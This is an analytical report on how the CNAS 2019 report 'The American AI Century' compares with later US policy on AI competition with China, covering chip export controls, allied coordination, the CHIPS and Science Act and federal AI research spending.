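# "The American AI Century" (CNAS, 2019) compared with later US policy on AI and China

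## What the 2019 report said and how it can be judged

CNAS's *The American AI Century* (2019) is a policy report on how the United States could keep its lead in artificial intelligence (AI) over other countries, above all China. CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a national security think tank in Washington. It released the report, written by Martijn Rasser, Megan Lamberth, Ainikki Riikonen, Chelsea Guo, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, on 17 December 2019. Rasser, the lead author, had been a senior intelligence officer at the CIA, and Scharre ran the CNAS programme on technology and national security. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, wrote the foreword. CNAS does not lobby, and it takes no institutional positions, so the views in the report are the authors' own.

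Over the next seven years, the US government took many steps that resemble the report's advice. It restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China and subsidised chip factories at home. Its policies on skilled immigration match the advice much less closely.

### Washington in late 2019

"The American AI Century" entered a debate already under way. In February 2019 President Trump had signed an executive order, the American AI Initiative, directing federal agencies to prioritise AI in their budgets and make computing power available for it. An updated federal research plan followed in June. Congress had set up an independent body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), to advise it and the president on AI and defence, and the commission delivered an interim report on 4 November. Policy towards Chinese companies was also hardening. The Commerce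 Department had restricted exports to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, and in October it added eight Chinese technology companies to its Entity List over human rights abuses in Xinjiang. American firms need a licence to supply foreign organisations on that list.

NSCAI planned to release its detailed recommendations in March 2021. Two days after the commission's interim report, Rasser argued in a commentary, *Artificial Intel*, that officials could not wait that long, and offered the forthcoming CNAS report as a list of steps to take in the meantime.

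The White House disputed the claim that it lacked a national AI strategy. In Foreign Policy's *The United States Needs a Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Rasser credited the executive order with a vision but called for a national strategy. Lynne Parker, then deputy chief technology officer of the United States, responded at the launch event in January 2020, "We clearly do have a national strategy on AI" (CNAS, *Transcript from U.S. AI Strategy Event*, 2020). The two sides disagreed more about money and detail than about direction. CNAS's main criticism of the executive order was that it set no budget targets.

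### The argument and the 25 recommendations

"The American AI Century" based its case for action on the claim that American leadership came from federal funding, which had paid for the research behind the transistor, the Global Positioning System and the internet. It said the country had since been coasting. Federal research and development (R&D) spending fell from about 1.2 percent of GDP in 1976 to around 0.7 percent in 2018. The American share of the world's R&D, public and private, fell from 69 percent in 1960 to 28 percent in 2016, while China's spending grew fast. The report concluded that without policy action, the United States was "at risk of ceding its leadership in AI".

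Most of those figures describe research of every kind. The evidence on AI itself was thinner and mixed. "The American AI Century" acknowledged that nobody outside China knew how much its government spent on AI research. Five big American technology companies had spent $80.5 billion on R&D in 2018, against $9.1 billion for Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent together. But the American share of global funding for AI start-ups had dropped below half in 2017, and China had taken the lead. Work told the CNAS audience that China had passed the United States in the number of AI papers as early as 2006, though American papers still had about 50 percent more citation impact. None of these numbers measured how good either country's AI systems were, so the warning was an extrapolation from inputs.

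"The American AI Century" was also broader than press coverage suggested. Knight (2019), in the WIRED article *Washington Must Bet Big on AI or Lose Its Global Clout*, wrote that the United States risked falling behind China. The report treated China as the main rival, but its list of countries catching up included European Union members, Japan, South Korea and Russia.

Unlike much of the discussion at the time, "The American AI Century" told policymakers to treat hardware as an equal part of the "talent-data-hardware triad" on which it said AI rests. Washington was then very worried about data. When Rasser asked Parker at the launch to name America's greatest relative weakness, Parker answered that it was access to data compared with China. Treating chips as equally important gave the government something physical to protect, which is far easier to stop at a border than algorithms or research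 papers.

Scharre told the launch audience that the report held 25 recommendations. The published summary groups them under seven headings:

| Area | Number | What the authors asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 3 | $25 billion a year of federal AI research money by fiscal 2025; tax credits and government data for private research; joint work with foreign researchers |
| Human talent | 5 | Better technical education; more university research money; more visas and easier permanent residence for skilled foreigners |
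| Illicit technology transfer | 3 | Cyber defence for small firms; visa screening for espionage; closer contact between counterintelligence officers and universities |
| AI hardware | 5 | Cheaper computing for researchers; export controls on chipmaking equipment; support for chip factories at home and with allies |
| AI norms | 3 | Leadership on acceptable uses of AI, alone and with allies; export controls aimed at human rights abuses |
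| Government readiness | 4 | Hiring reform; agency budgets for AI; newer IT; an official definition of AI |
| Standards and measurement | 2 | A standing federal subcommittee; a permanent watch on AI progress worldwide |

The recommendations on norms, standards and government hiring bear less directly on competition with China, and the comparison with later policy leaves them out.

### Chips, factories and machines

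An AI system learns from its training data through an enormous number of calculations, which run on specialised chips. This was already expensive in 2019. "The American AI Century" put the computing cost of AlphaGo Zero, a program built by the AI company DeepMind to play the board game Go, at around $35 million. It also noted that the computing used in the largest training runs was doubling every three and a half months.

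Designing a chip and making it are separate businesses. American companies led in design, with roughly half of the world market, but most manufacturing took place in Asia. Taiwan accounted for over 70 percent of production at "pure play" foundries, the factories that make chips designed by other companies. A new chip factory cost $10 billion to $20 billion.

A fab's machines in turn limit what it can make. The most demanding are lithography machines, which project light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating to print the outlines of the circuits. Light of a shorter wavelength can print smaller circuits. "The American AI Century" reported that companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held 90 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML was the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that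 print the most advanced chips.

China imported most of its chips and wanted to make more of its own. It needed foreign machines to do that, which *The American AI Century* saw as a source of US leverage. A country that cannot buy advanced chips can try to build fabs, but if it cannot buy the machines either, it must first learn to make them, which is harder. *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives much the same account. It says China depended entirely on the United States and its allies for advanced commercial chips, had made home-grown equipment a priority, and faced serious weaknesses in building it. The argument depends on how long those weaknesses last, because the leverage shrinks as China learns to make the machines. *The American AI Century* did not estimate how many years the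 leverage would hold.

### Premises, forecasts and advice

Different statements in the report need different tests. The 90 percent figure is a premise about the world in 2019, which industry statistics from that period can confirm or refute. Later events do not affect whether it was right then, but it could be out of date by 2026, which matters to anyone reusing the argument.

"The American AI Century" makes few forecasts and gives no probabilities. The clearest forecast is that China was "on track" to pass the United States in total R&D spending, after adjusting for prices, "as soon as 2019". Later spending data can test this, but the wording is loose enough that a defender could still point to "as soon as" if China took several years longer. A few other dated projections concern shortages of technical workers, and at least one of those came from an outside study by Deloitte and a manufacturers'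 association.

"The American AI Century" gives conditional warnings, and the central one, that the US lead in AI is at risk unless the government acts, is very hard to test. If the government acts and the country keeps its lead, the warning stands because action averted the danger. It can also stand if the country keeps its lead without government action, because "at risk" never meant "certain". Actual policy fell between those two cases, with some of the advice taken up and some ignored, which makes the warning even harder to judge. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence later came a little closer to a forecast in *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, which gave China "a reasonable chance" of overtaking the United States as the leading centre of AI innovation within a decade. That forecast has a deadline, though "reasonable"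 could mean 20 percent or 50.

A recommendation, such as the one to control chipmaking equipment together with allies, can be judged by whether the government followed it and whether the results were good, rather than by whether it is true. "The American AI Century" also presents some of its proposals as a package. It acknowledges that equipment controls would reduce American toolmakers' sales, and recommends federal research money and support for domestic factories to make up for the loss. If a government adopts the controls without that money and support, the results are not a fair test of the advice.

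### Three questions for each policy

The report's recommendations on export controls, federal money and foreign talent can each be judged by asking whether the recommendation was carried out, whether the expected result followed, and whether the report deserves any credit.

A law or rule alone does not show that the government carried out a recommendation. For example, CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* reports that chipmaking equipment was on the American control list for China before the later tightening, but officials approved most of the licence applications, so most of the trade continued. Similarly, Congress can authorise spending and never provide the money.

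Results are harder to judge because this requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. For example, some of China's progress in making its own chipmaking equipment would have come without US export controls, though critics of the controls can present it as a reaction to them. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, traces China's ambition to end its dependence on foreign equipment to long before the United States expanded its controls. Likewise, an American lead in 2026 does not by itself show that earlier policies worked.

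How much credit the report deserves is the easiest question to get wrong, because the report has a documented link to NSCAI, the government's main advisory body on AI. NSCAI had 15 commissioners, and its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) lists Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as chairman and Robert Work as vice chairman. Work also wrote the foreword to the CNAS report, and he had earlier been chief executive of CNAS and had hired Scharre. At the launch, Work spoke of "a lot of interaction" between the commission, Scharre's team and the White House.

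NSCAI submitted its final report on 1 March 2021 after a unanimous vote, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). Its chapter *Technology Protection* urged targeted controls on key chipmaking equipment and a common licensing policy with the Netherlands and Japan. The CNAS report already contained the idea.

That still does not prove that the report influenced policy. At the launch on 10 January 2020, Parker praised the "synergy" between the report and what the administration was already doing, and Olivia Zetter, the commission's director of research, was encouraged by the "alignment" between all three efforts. The launch came less than four weeks after publication, far too soon for the report to have produced the agreement. These people had been talking to one another and had reached similar views. NSCAI may also have influenced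 the CNAS report, which came out six weeks after NSCAI's interim report and cited it.

The idea of controlling chipmaking equipment also had other sources. Foundation for American Innovation's *Export Control Loopholes* calls it an issue that President Trump identified in 2019, and Wilse-Samson's online textbook, *High Technology Competition*, dates the block on EUV sales to China to the same year. Jason Matheny, an NSCAI commissioner, was the founding director of CSET, which did its own detailed work on the equipment. NSCAI's advice also differed from that of CNAS. "The American AI Century" called for "broad restrictions" and named South Korea and Singapore as partners alongside the Netherlands and Japan. NSCAI wanted narrower controls, focused mostly on high-end lithography, and named only the Netherlands and Japan.

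Better evidence of influence would be an official document that cites the report, an account from someone who took part in the decision, or an unusual detail that reappears in a law or rule. An author's later career is weaker evidence. Horowitz, one of the six authors, later directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, but officials bring ideas to a job from many places. The report proposed a student visa tied to ten years of work in the United States, which is unusual enough that its enactment by Congress would suggest the report's influence. Support for working with allies to control chipmaking equipment was too common by 2021 for the adoption of that policy to suggest the same.

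## Export controls on chipmaking equipment and AI chips

CNAS recommended broad restrictions, agreed with allies, on selling chipmaking equipment to China. But it said export controls on the chips themselves "should be rare and targeted", and gave as its example the measures against Huawei and a few other firms with ties to China's armed forces.

Because American, Japanese and Dutch companies dominated the equipment market, their governments could cut off most of China's supply by acting together. If the United States acted alone, Chinese buyers could turn to Japanese and Dutch firms.

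NSCAI, the commission that advised Congress and the president on AI, warned in its *Blueprint for Action*, part of its 2021 final report, that sweeping controls on general-use chips would badly damage the US chip industry and could make the country less competitive overall. For high-end AI chips, it proposed only restrictions on their use in mass surveillance and a requirement to report sales to China.

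NSCAI wanted the three governments to refuse, as a rule, to license exports of EUV and immersion lithography machines to China. Immersion machines are the best of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) generation and sharpen the image by passing light through a layer of water. NSCAI's goal was for the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in chip design and manufacturing.

CNAS wanted federal money to offset toolmakers' lost sales. Those losses mattered because toolmakers pay for research out of their profits, and much of the industry's recent growth came from Chinese spending on new fabs.

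### The October 2022 rule

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, restricted sales of both machines and chips to China. Two months later Rasser, the CNAS report's lead author, analysed the rule with Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, divided it into five parts, which compare with the 2019 advice as follows:

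| What the rule restricted | Comparison with the CNAS advice |
|---|---|
| Leading graphics processing units (GPUs), the main chips for training AI, to any buyer in China | Departs from it: CNAS wanted chip controls on a few companies |
| American machines specific to making advanced logic chips | Follows it on the target, but without the allies |
| Servicing and other help from US citizens, residents and companies for advanced Chinese fabs | Goes further: CNAS wrote about sales |
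| American parts, software and know-how for building chipmaking machines in China | Serves the same aim, one step further up the supply chain |
| Goods for Chinese supercomputers, and for 28 companies that had supported military computing | Partly matches the advice to target particular companies |

The chip ban also covered chips made outside the United States. Under the "foreign direct product rule", the United States claims control over foreign goods made with American technology or equipment. Every chip factory uses at least some American machines, so the rule covered every leading GPU in the world. BIS said it would normally refuse licences.

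The equipment controls covered American machines that had no foreign equivalent at the time, but Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASM International of the Netherlands could build substitutes within months. Chipmaking machines also need constant servicing, and the limits on that had a similar gap. The Dutch lithography company ASML quickly withdrew its American staff from work in China, but its Dutch engineers could continue.

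The controls on machines and servicing were meant to stop China from making logic chips at about 16 nanometres and below. (These "node" labels name generations of chip technology, and newer generations have smaller numbers.) NSCAI had also set its limit at 16 nanometres. The match is weak evidence of influence, because chipmakers switch from flat to three-dimensional transistors around there, which makes it an obvious place for a limit.

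Rasser's description of the rule's purpose matched the 2019 report. In *US Hits China with Sweeping Tech Export Controls* (Hille and Sevastopulo, 2022), Rasser said the strategy was "to deny China the capability to indigenise its semiconductor industry".

### Acting before the allies agreed

CNAS had called for working "in concert with allies". The Biden administration tried this first, discussing equipment controls with the Dutch and Japanese governments from the time it took office in January 2021. The Dutch were willing to block EUV machines but did not accept the American threshold for older types of equipment. Japan was more sympathetic but had no reason to act without the Dutch. The United States went ahead alone, and by restricting its own companies first, it showed the allies that it was willing to bear some of the cost.

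Japan and the Netherlands followed the United States, at least in part. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, describes the sequence. In January 2023 the three governments reportedly reached an informal understanding, whose terms they did not publish, to restrict lithography machines above certain performance levels. Japan then widened its controls on equipment related to immersion lithography, and the Netherlands began requiring licences for advanced immersion machines. The Dutch government did not extend its controls to more machines, including measurement and inspection tools, until September 2024. That December the United States tightened its own rules again, partly to restrict software that helps older machines print finer circuits.

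The delay gave Chinese chipmakers about two years to stockpile equipment, and their orders from ASML boomed. In late 2022 Rasser and Wolf put China's share of ASML's revenue at nearly 15 percent. By 2024 it was more than a third, or almost $12 billion. CNAS had worried that controls would deprive toolmakers of income for research. This did not happen to ASML in the first two years, but other toolmakers did lose sales. ASM International expected the American rule to cut its Chinese sales by 40 percent. China accounted for about 16 percent of its revenue, so the cut would have reduced its total revenue by roughly 6 percent.

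### Rasser and Wolf's case for the rule

Rasser and Wolf endorsed the whole approach, including the chip ban. They wrote that, despite some flaws, the administration "got the scope, scale, and, critically, the timing right". This was a clear change for Rasser from "rare and targeted" controls. The 2019 advice on chips depended on who was buying, but by 2022 Rasser and Wolf considered China's ability to produce advanced chips and supercomputers a security risk, whoever used them.

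Rasser and Wolf answered the objection that the chip ban came too early. According to this objection, the computing needed to train a leading AI model was doubling about every ten months, so a ban would hurt China more if the United States waited. They replied that nobody could predict the best moment, especially as China was hiding its progress. Researchers might also find methods that needed less computing, and Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad, which the controls did not prohibit.

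The point about renting proved correct, and Washington took four years to act on it. Chips have remained important despite the possibility that AI would need much less computing, and in late 2026 both sides of the American debate still treat access to them as a major source of power over China.

The other objection was that a ban would push China to build its own industry faster. Rasser and Wolf agreed that it would make China more eager to do so, but argued that "China cannot will its way to autarky". China had missed the production targets it set in 2015, and it lacked skills, components and experienced engineers that money alone could not buy. They were more worried that companies in allied countries would design American technology out of their products.

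Their expectations about allies were largely accurate. They cited a press report that a deal could come as early as January 2023, and one was reached that month. They also thought the allies were unlikely to stop their own citizens from servicing machines in China. In 2026, ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reported that ASML and Tokyo Electron were still servicing machines in Chinese fabs known to produce advanced chips.

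Rasser and Wolf were less accurate about Chinese retaliation. They thought it "unlikely" that Beijing would restrict exports of rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics, because that would be highly escalatory. In 2023 China began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two other metals important for chips, and in April 2025 it did the same for seven rare earths. Anyone who relied on the forecast to plan for the next few years would have underestimated the risk. However, the 2025 move was a response to American tariffs, and the forecast arguably concerned only the reaction to the October 2022 rule.

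### Chip controls after 2022

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, found a way around the first chip limits within weeks. Its A800 could calculate about as fast as the banned A100 but fell under the threshold because it exchanged data with other chips more slowly. BIS extended the limits to cover the A800 in October 2023, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20.

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 sales by requiring a licence, but in July it said it would allow them. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. A year later the government was still allowing H200 sales case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia's Blackwell chips are one generation ahead of the H200.

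The controls also spread to countries other than China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in its briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

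A regulation in force since 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese developers' remote access to American chips, which they had been renting in data centres outside China. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need a licence, because officials see a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. There is an exception for American-owned buyers.

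The rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies in "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips, as quoted in Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Chip controls now differ greatly from the 2019 advice. They cover whole countries and continue to apply after a chip is sold, though the same government licenses some powerful chips for export to China.

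### The MATCH Act

Equipment controls, which CNAS had put first, moved more slowly. ChinaTalk found no substantive American update after December 2024. In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware). It would ban sales of immersion lithography machines to anyone in China and stop companies from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese fabs. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. After that, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies through the foreign direct product rule. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reported that an amendment had removed a blanket ban on machines that etch at very low temperatures.

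The servicing ban could have the largest effect, because it would apply to machines that China already owns. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the tools would stop working within a year, but ChinaTalk was doubtful. ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly employ Chinese engineers to service the tools, and those engineers could take jobs with the fabs. Spare parts would be harder to replace, especially for lithography.

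Threatening allies in this way also differs from the cooperation CNAS had in mind. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* argues that the Netherlands and Japan cannot on their own control goods outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export control agreement. But both countries have issued their own controls since 2023, so the legal obstacle cannot be absolute. There is also political resistance from the Dutch, whose trade minister, Sjoerdsma, planned to visit Washington in the second week of December to oppose the bill.

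The MATCH Act's prospects were uncertain at that point. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach it and two other export control bills to the annual defence bill. Five days later IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego considered the act too broad and thought it might slip to the following year.

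### How many chips China can make

Immersion machines matter because Chinese companies have learned to make fairly advanced chips with them. The companies use multi-patterning, exposing the same layer of a chip several times to print details too fine for a single exposure. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, made and sold 7-nanometre chips this way in 2022 without any EUV machines.

AEI estimated how much capacity China gained from one year of purchases. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines suitable for this work in 2024, and Chinese buyers accounted for 70 percent of its immersion sales, which implies about 90 machines. This figure is rough because a share of revenue may differ from a share of machines.

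Each machine can make at most 2.4 million passes over a silicon wafer in a year, so 90 machines could make about 216 million. A 7-nanometre chip requires more than 80 lithography steps, and immersion machines must perform each of the dozen or so most critical steps two to four times. That comes to between 90 and 120 passes per wafer, or around 2 million wafers a year if the machines never stopped. AEI estimates "several million" wafers, which seems high unless other machines handle the easier steps.

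Even a fraction of 2 million wafers would be more than Huawei needs for its AI chips, because a wafer holds dozens of large chips and Huawei aimed to make 1.6 million in 2026. But AEI also puts China's current output at only 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the US-led chip industry.

The two estimates are compatible because lithography is only one of the limits on production. Multi-patterning raises costs and ruins many chips. AEI reports that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 percent more than that of TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, and that as few as 20 percent of the chips may work. China also lacks enough advanced memory and enough capacity to package chips into finished processors. Some of the 90 machines probably went to memory makers. Huawei shipped about 800,000 AI processors in 2025, but most contained chips that TSMC had made before sanctions took effect. As that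 stock runs out, Huawei's output will better reflect what Chinese fabs can do.

The history of lithography exports to China supports the CNAS argument for acting with allies. The Dutch government has blocked sales of EUV lithography machines to China since 2019, and China still has none. Immersion lithography machines stayed on sale for longer, and Chinese fabs bought them in large numbers. NSCAI had recommended export controls on both types in 2021.

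### The gap in computing power and the cost of self-reliance

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by a research firm in December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. In one scenario, Washington strikes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through US cloud providers. In the other, it enforces strict controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws H200 licences. Strict enforcement would double the American advantage in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 the result depends heavily on how fast China expands its own chip production:

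| US policy | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between the two policies is the most likely.

The gap between finished American and Chinese AI models is much smaller. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from benchmark scores that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, which are American. Having several times as much computing power has therefore not given the US a long lead in publicly available models. Rented and smuggled chips may explain part of this. The shortage of computing power affects Chinese companies more when they serve large numbers of users, and AEI says they don't have enough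 to do so worldwide.

Critics say strict controls will destroy the advantage they are meant to protect, because each further restriction gives Chinese toolmakers more customers and leaves Washington with less to bargain with. CSIS points out that in December 2025 China told its fabs to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. Jensen Huang of Nvidia makes a similar case for selling chips to China.

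By Rhodium Group's figures, strict controls would leave a much larger gap in 2030 than a policy of deals if they had no effect on Chinese production. If the critics are right and the controls turn slow growth in Chinese production into fast growth, the gap would be fivefold under either policy, and the United States would have given up the sales without widening it.

The best reply is that China was trying to end its dependence on foreign machines long before 2022 but still can't build enough of its own for lithography. CSIS itself says that domestic production meets only about 1 percent of the country's lithography needs. The reply is weaker for other equipment. ChinaTalk judges Chinese machines for etching silicon and depositing thin layers on it to be at or near the level that advanced chips require, so controls on those tools may already be becoming less effective. The leverage that CNAS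 described in 2019 has lasted best in lithography.

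## Federal money for chip factories and AI research

CNAS wanted federal spending to accompany the export controls it recommended. It proposed fairly modest measures for chip factories and $25 billion a year for AI research, five times what it thought the government was spending. The government instead committed tens of billions of dollars to factories and a few billion a year to AI research.

### Three proposals for factories

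CNAS expected that bringing chip production back to the United States would be expensive even with subsidies, so it suggested that the government choose the most suitable existing US-owned plants and help pay to upgrade them. Some plants need new equipment every two or three years to stay competitive.

CNAS saw the military as the main customer. The Pentagon accredited "trusted" chipmakers and got most of its advanced custom chips from IBM's plants. Those plants lost their accreditation when GlobalFoundries, a US-based company with owners in the United Arab Emirates, bought them. The Pentagon kept buying chips from them because it had no alternative. Military and intelligence agencies need too few chips to keep an advanced factory of their own profitable, so CNAS proposed partnerships with American companies.

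CNAS also wanted an international consortium to share the cost of new fabs. It named the United States, Japan and the Netherlands as members because they led in chipmaking equipment. It did not name Taiwan or South Korea, whose companies were the best at running advanced fabs.

### The CHIPS and Science Act

Congress created a subsidy programme for chip factories in its defence act for fiscal 2021, but did not fund it until the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. The 2022 act provided $39 billion for manufacturing, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2025). It also provided $11 billion for chip research and a tax credit worth 25 percent of a company's investment in chip plants.

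By January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded $30.7 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans for 40 projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. NIST's *The CHIPS Program Office Vision for Success* lists the awards by company, and these were the largest:

| Company | Home country | Maximum grant | Main sites |
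|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | United States | $7.9 billion | Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio, Oregon |
| TSMC | Taiwan | $6.6 billion | Arizona |
| Micron | United States | $6.2 billion | New York, Idaho |
| Samsung | South Korea | $4.7 billion | Texas |
| Texas Instruments | United States | $1.6 billion | Texas, Utah |
| GlobalFoundries | United States | $1.5 billion | New York, Vermont |

TSMC and Samsung together received more than a third of the promised grants.

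The tax credit may be worth more than the grants. Intel expected to claim it on over $100 billion of investment, according to the Arizona Technology Council's *Intel Finalizes $7.86B Funding Award under U.S. CHIPS Act*. At 25 percent, the credit could come to more than $25 billion, over three times Intel's $7.86 billion grant. In July 2025 Congress raised the rate to 35 percent. The credit on a $20 billion fab would rise from $5 billion to $7 billion if all the spending qualified. Companies must start construction before 31 December 2026 to qualify.

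Some of the money paid for modernising older plants, as CNAS had suggested, but most of the large awards supported new ones. For AI chips, this was the better choice. GlobalFoundries had stopped developing 7-nanometre chips in 2018, which left Intel as the only US-owned maker of logic chips near the leading edge, and Nvidia relied on TSMC. Upgrading American-owned plants might have helped the Pentagon but would not have brought Nvidia's production to the United States. Low military demand also mattered less for a plant that could sell to Apple and Nvidia.

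### Government shares and cancelled research

The Trump administration kept the factory subsidies but changed the terms. In August 2025 it agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in Intel in return for $8.9 billion it had already promised the company. Unpaid CHIPS grants made up $5.7 billion of this. The other $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme for making military chips at Intel and the closest match to the partnerships CNAS had proposed.

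By June 2026 the subsidy programme covered 49 projects at 24 companies, according to GAO (2026). Commerce had amended the awards of 14 companies and now considered taking equity when it made awards. Manufacturing Dive reported that Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion, about a third of the $39 billion.

Shares can make money for taxpayers, which a grant cannot. But they also give the government a financial interest in Intel, which competes with other companies the government subsidises. The government also now profits from some chip sales to China, even though it restricts such sales. Intel earned 27 percent of its 2023 revenue in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why the CHIPS Act fell short of its strategic promise*.

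Chip research did much worse than factories. According to Legis1's summary of GAO's findings, Commerce cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion for chip research because it wanted the programmes to match the administration's priorities. One award was for the National Semiconductor Technology Center, which Congress had required Commerce to set up, and GAO found the plan for re-establishing it too vague. CNAS had asked for federal research on chip design, manufacturing and packaging to help offset the cost of export controls, which remained in place when Commerce cancelled the awards.

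### What the American plants make

TSMC began making 4-nanometre chips in Arizona in late 2024, and in October 2025 it and Nvidia presented the first wafer of Blackwell AI chips made there. Intel was also starting production in Arizona with its most advanced process, 18A. So the United States can now make leading AI chips, which it could not do in 2019. In October 2025, however, the Blackwell wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. The Commerce Department promised the packaging company Amkor up to $407 million for a plant in Peoria, Arizona, to help expand chip packaging in the United States.

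GAO's first review found only one of the 40 projects complete, MeriTalk reported. By April 2026 companies had met every required milestone on time, according to Manufacturing Dive, though the milestones measure construction more than the plants' ability to compete on cost.

TSMC announced its Arizona plant in May 2020, two years before the Act, and Intel's award went to plans it had already announced. Both companies may have expected subsidies when they made those plans, so the money may still have been necessary. In March 2025 TSMC raised its planned American investment by $100 billion, to $165 billion, without a new grant. In January 2026 Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States as part of a trade deal that lowered tariffs. The tax credit, the threat of tariffs and demand from American AI companies probably all contributed, but it is hard to say how much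 each did.

"The American AI Century" was right that chip factories would be expensive, and its range of $10 billion to $20 billion per factory now looks low. TSMC's original plan for three factories in Arizona came to $65 billion, an average of nearly $22 billion each.

The allied consortium did not happen in the form CNAS described. Japan and the European Union set up their own subsidy programmes, and Japan paid TSMC to build a factory there. The CHIPS and Science Act included $500 million for work with other countries on supply chains and secure telecoms, far too little to build a chip factory. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that coordinate on AI supply chains, but its members did not agree to fund factories jointly. Governments found it easier to attract the same few manufacturers separately, which spread production more widely.

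### The $25 billion target for AI research

CNAS proposed spending $25 billion on AI research by fiscal 2025, five times its estimate for fiscal 2020. That estimate combined about $4 billion in unclassified defence spending, from a Bloomberg analysis, with the nearly $1 billion the White House had requested for civilian agencies. Reaching the target meant increasing spending by about 38 percent a year. CNAS argued that $25 billion was affordable because it was less than 19 percent of the unclassified research budget requested for fiscal 2020, and noted that NASA had spent an average of $37.7 billion a year, adjusted for inflation, during the Apollo programme. These comparisons show that the country could afford the increase, but give no reason to choose a fivefold increase over a twofold or tenfold one.

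Lynne Parker, the White House official at the report's launch, neither accepted nor rejected the number. She said that a year earlier the government had not known what it spent on AI research, and that it had to start from the agency-by-agency baseline of civilian spending it had only just produced. Parker agreed that more money would help and said the right amount was "more than $2 billion", but called the $200 billion some people had suggested a bit of an overreach, according to the CNAS transcript.

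NSCAI's final report set a higher target in 2021, recommending that civilian AI research spending double every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026.

The most useful official count comes from NITRD (2026), the federal programme that coordinates computing research. Its figures for AI add up to about $4.2 billion for fiscal 2025, including Pentagon research. That is about a sixth of the $25 billion CNAS target and 2 percent of the $192.2 billion that the Congressional Research Service estimates for all federal research that year. The White House never requested close to $25 billion. The Biden administration's request for fiscal 2025 was $3.3 billion (NITRD, 2024).

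But this count is narrower than the one behind the target. NITRD includes less than $0.9 billion of defence spending for 2025, while the Bloomberg figure for 2020 was $4 billion. GovWin's *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* uses a much broader count and found that the Pentagon had requested $19.8 billion in research and development money for programmes that use AI. Adding the $3.3 billion that NITRD counts outside the Pentagon gives about $23 billion, which is close to the target. But this total overstates spending on AI, because GovWin counts the whole cost of a programme even if AI is only a small part of it.

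The civilian figures are easier to compare. They rose from a request of nearly $1 billion in 2020 to an estimated $3.3 billion in 2025. That is a more than threefold increase, short of the fivefold rise CNAS wanted, and some of it may reflect changes in what agencies report. CNAS had asked for an official definition of AI to help track spending, and warned that agencies without new money might relabel old projects.

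### Recent budgets

For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration requested $2.8 billion for AI research, a third less than the 2025 estimate. Congress rejected many of the wider science cuts in that budget, so actual spending may be higher. The administration then proposed similar or deeper cuts for 2027 (ASME, *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*).

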